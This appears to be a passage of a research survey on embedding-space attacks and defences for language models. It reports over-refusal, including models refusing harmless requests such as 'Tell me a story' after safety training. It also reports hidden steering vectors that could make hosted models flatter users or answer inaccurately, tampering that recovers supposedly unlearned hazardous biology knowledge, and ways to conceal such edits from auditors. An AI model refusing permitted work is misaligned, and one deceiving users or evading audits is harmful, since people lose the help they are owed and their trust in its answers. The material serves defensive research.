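| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 91.0% | 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 86.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 86.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 91.1% | 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 64.0% | 41.8% |

Every model became safer but less useful, and Mistral lost most of its usefulness. Fu and Wang's own version of the method adds a penalty for uneven singular values in the embedding matrix. This version raised the win rate to 65.1% in Vicuna and 29.1% in Mistral but protected them slightly less. It lowered the win rate further in the other four models, including by 16 points in Llama-3.1.

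Standard tests can miss this kind of damage. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that evaluators often run multiple-choice tests without the chat format that real users get, so a model can score well on them and still refuse most requests in a conversation. One model trained on text attacks refused "Tell me a story" but told one when asked politely, because it had partly learned to refuse commands. Xhonneux and colleagues' own models had the same problem but refused far fewer harmless requests.

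*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) weights each training example in proportion to exp(loss / c), so the examples the model handles worst count most. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight when c is 1, but only 55% when c is 10. With one way of setting c, Llama-3-8B resisted every attack in the test but answered only 26 of 40 harmless requests. With another, it answered all 40, but 4.5% of attacks succeeded.

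The best results came from adding Zhang and colleagues' weighting to MixAT, a 2025 method that trains on both altered embeddings and text attacks. In Zephyr-7B, MixAT alone let 1.25% of attacks through and answered 97.5% of the harmless requests. With the weighting, the figures were 0% and 100%. But the attack tests used only 40 harmful requests, and zero failures out of 40 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7%.

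Training with altered embeddings doesn't always work better than training on text. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. On their test, undefended Llama-3.1-8B followed such instructions 98% of the time. Training on simple text examples cut this to 1.8%, while six versions with altered embeddings cut it to between 2.2% and 7.0%. One of the two versions that reached 2.2% also lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 46.5% to 25.9%. The researchers returned to text, partly because attackers in this setting can only send text. Their final defence for Qwen3.6-27B, which uses much stronger text attacks in training, cut the success rate of one of the strongest known attacks to 8.8%, compared with 78.8% for the best earlier open defence. It did not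 noticeably lower the model's scores on nine tests of usefulness.

### Training on hidden states and voting over noise

Other researchers apply adversarial training to hidden states. Chen, Wang and colleagues argue in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) that earlier versions prepare a model for too few kinds of failure, because each training step pushes it towards one fixed harmful answer. Their method learns many changes to an early layer at once, favouring those that shift a later layer strongly and in different ways. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all these changes, while keeping its original answers to harmless ones.

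In Llama-3-8B, the standard form of hidden-state training cut the average harmfulness score across seven attacks from 15.7 to 6.6 out of 100, but raised the share of harmless requests that the model refused from 10% to 38%. With the new method, the harmfulness score fell to 4.2 and the model refused 20% of the harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, these refusals rose from 6% to 22% with the standard method and to 12% with the new one. The harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so everyday users would see fewer refusals. But the training data included other requests from the same collection, so the increase in refusals may be larger on a different test. Chen and colleagues note that adding vectors reaches only hidden states close to ordinary ones.

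Random noise can break refusals, but it can also protect them when the model's answer is chosen by a vote across noisy copies of the request. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) make ten copies of a user's request and add different noise to the embeddings of each. They use a vote across the copies to choose each of the first 20 tokens of the answer, which usually determine whether the model refuses. If each copy independently had an 80% chance of producing a refusal, at least six of the ten would do so 97% of the time.

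In Vicuna-13B, strong noise cut the success of one text attack from 94% to 2% and of another from 84% to 30%. It also lowered the model's score for following precise instructions from 47% to 27.5%. Weaker noise kept that score at 44%, but the second attack still succeeded half the time. This defence can protect whoever hosts the model from attacks by its users, but anyone who has the weights can switch it off.

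### When the prompt log looks ordinary

Auditors often start by reading a model's prompts. Prompt logs usually store text or token IDs, which stay the same if someone alters a token's embedding vector. Storing the vectors as well only partly solves this problem, because the words nearest to a vector may be unrelated to its effect.

An inspector can notice that an input vector doesn't belong without understanding what it means. When the input is text, every input vector should exactly match a row of the model's embedding table. Any other vector is a sign that someone has intervened. The intervention may be malicious, but companies also have legitimate uses for such vectors, including soft prompts and hiding their own instructions from competitors.

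The inspector also needs to know that the table is genuine. *Embedding Poisoning* (2025), which studies attacks through modified model files, suggests checking each file's hash. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and changing even one number in the table almost certainly changes the hash. This check requires a trusted hash of the original file, and it can't distinguish tampering from legitimate fine-tuning, since both change the file. The paper also recommends searching for code that alters the vectors as the model runs, since such code could leave the weights untouched.

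*LLM Security* (2025), another survey, describes a more detailed check that subtracts each token's original embedding from its embedding in the suspect table. Several methods covered earlier would leave a recognizable pattern in the differences. If someone had built TinyTE's shift into the table, the difference would be the same for every ordinary token. An edit to one word would change a single row. Full fine-tuning can move every row a little, so a small malicious edit could be hard to find.

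*Embedding Poisoning* also proposes finding the token nearest to each altered vector. Replacing the altered vector with that token's own vector would completely undo a small change, even if nobody knew what the change had done. This would work less well on vectors far from any token, and the replacement can keep part of a trained vector's effect. The paper suggests these ideas for future research, so how well they would work in practice is unknown.

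Attackers can adapt to defences. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an embedding attack that greatly weakened an existing method for removing hidden behaviour. That method may also work poorly if the defender guesses wrong about what the attacker wanted the model to do.

### Changes that a host or distributor could make

A host could use a vector to make a model flatter users, praise a product or answer less accurately on some subject, without changing any visible prompt. In laboratory work, Hewitt and colleagues trained new words that made models flatter users or give wrong answers, and Dong and colleagues replaced whole system prompts with one token. These results show that the means exist, but not that any host has used them this way.

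A host can also steer a model with a hidden system prompt or by fine-tuning it. The main advantage of a steering vector is that it is easier to conceal. An employee who reads the system prompt won't find it there, and the host can apply it to some users and not others without keeping a second copy of the model.

Users can't inspect a host's files, so they have to test the model's behaviour. If the model is open, an outsider can run a genuine copy on the same prompts and compare the answers. Rounding differences alone can change the wording, so the comparison has to measure a particular trait across many answers.

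Suppose the genuine copy flatters the user in 10% of its answers and the hosted copy in 20%. With 200 answers from each, the gap would be about 2.8 times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce. Detecting a gap half as large would take roughly four times as many answers. Outsiders have no genuine copy of a closed model to compare with. Any host might also treat testers differently from other users.

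People who download a model can check its hash against the one its developer published. That protects them from a dishonest distributor, but not from a developer who altered the model before publishing it.

### What tests on text leave out

A safety test can find a failure, but it can't show that there isn't a worse one:

worst answer found in tests ≤ worst answer to any text ≤ worst answer to any input vectors

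The first gap can't be closed by testing every text, because there are far too many. The second gap exists because text reaches only a small part of the possible input. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should do as engineers do and test models under harsher conditions than those expected in use. Their tests include changes to embeddings, hidden states and weights.

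They used these tests to check whether unlearning works. Unlearning is training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, in this case hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge, where guessing gives about 25%. Eight unlearning methods lowered this to between 24% and 32%. The best text attacks raised the scores to at most 39%, which would suggest that most of the knowledge was gone. But after the most effective tampering, seven of the eight versions scored between 57% and 71%. The eighth scored 36%, but it had lost much of its ability to write fluently.

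Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering, so these figures don't show what changes to embeddings can do alone. But embedding changes have an advantage as a test because they leave the weights unchanged and have much less capacity to teach the model new facts. Schwinn and colleagues propose using them to question models that have supposedly forgotten something. A vector trained on a single question could still contain its answer, so Che and colleagues require each change to work across many questions.

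Testing a model with altered embeddings can also show that it may be vulnerable to text attacks nobody has discovered yet. In Che and colleagues' experiments, models that were more vulnerable to embedding changes also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the two kinds of vulnerability, but only in a few versions of one Gemma model.

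The second gap is relevant to ordinary users because they can submit images and sound. The vectors for these inputs aren't in the embedding table, so an inspector can't check them for exact matches. They can also be far from any word's vector, as Kielian and colleagues' speech vectors were, and so lie well outside the small region that embedding-space adversarial training covers.

Safety training on text may still carry over to images. In their work on prompt injection, Chen and colleagues found that their text-trained model also resisted instructions hidden in images, although they hadn't trained it to. This is encouraging, but it concerns one kind of attack, so developers still need to test images directly.

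### The objection from fine-tuning

For open models, the discovery that altered embeddings can break refusals adds only modestly to the danger of misuse, because anyone who has the weights can already fine-tune the refusals away. Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Training a model to withstand altered embeddings therefore does little to stop someone who has the weights and wants to misuse it.

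The objection is weaker for hosted models because most users can't change the weights, and adversarial training on embeddings can make the model more resistant to the text they send. The objection also doesn't cover concealment. Fine-tuning changes the weight files, which a hash would reveal, but a host can insert a vector while the model runs and leave the files unchanged.

### What alignment could gain

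The same methods can correct an unwanted trait, such as long-windedness, with little computation, and the host can undo the change by removing the vector. This suits bad habits better than dangerous abilities, because anyone with the weights can leave the vector out. Changing hidden states during training can make more lasting corrections, also with little computation. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) train a model on 66 statements from personality research instead of harmful requests, while disturbing its hidden states, to make it harder to talk into harmful behaviour. The training takes minutes on one graphics card and uses 75 times fewer examples than the standard method.

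New words could help people and models refer to concepts they don't yet share. A developer might train a word for a behaviour that is easy to recognize in examples but hard to describe, then ask the model to avoid that behaviour or point it out in another model's answers. The developer would need to test each use separately, since a word that works for one may fail for the other, and the model's explanation of the word may be wrong.
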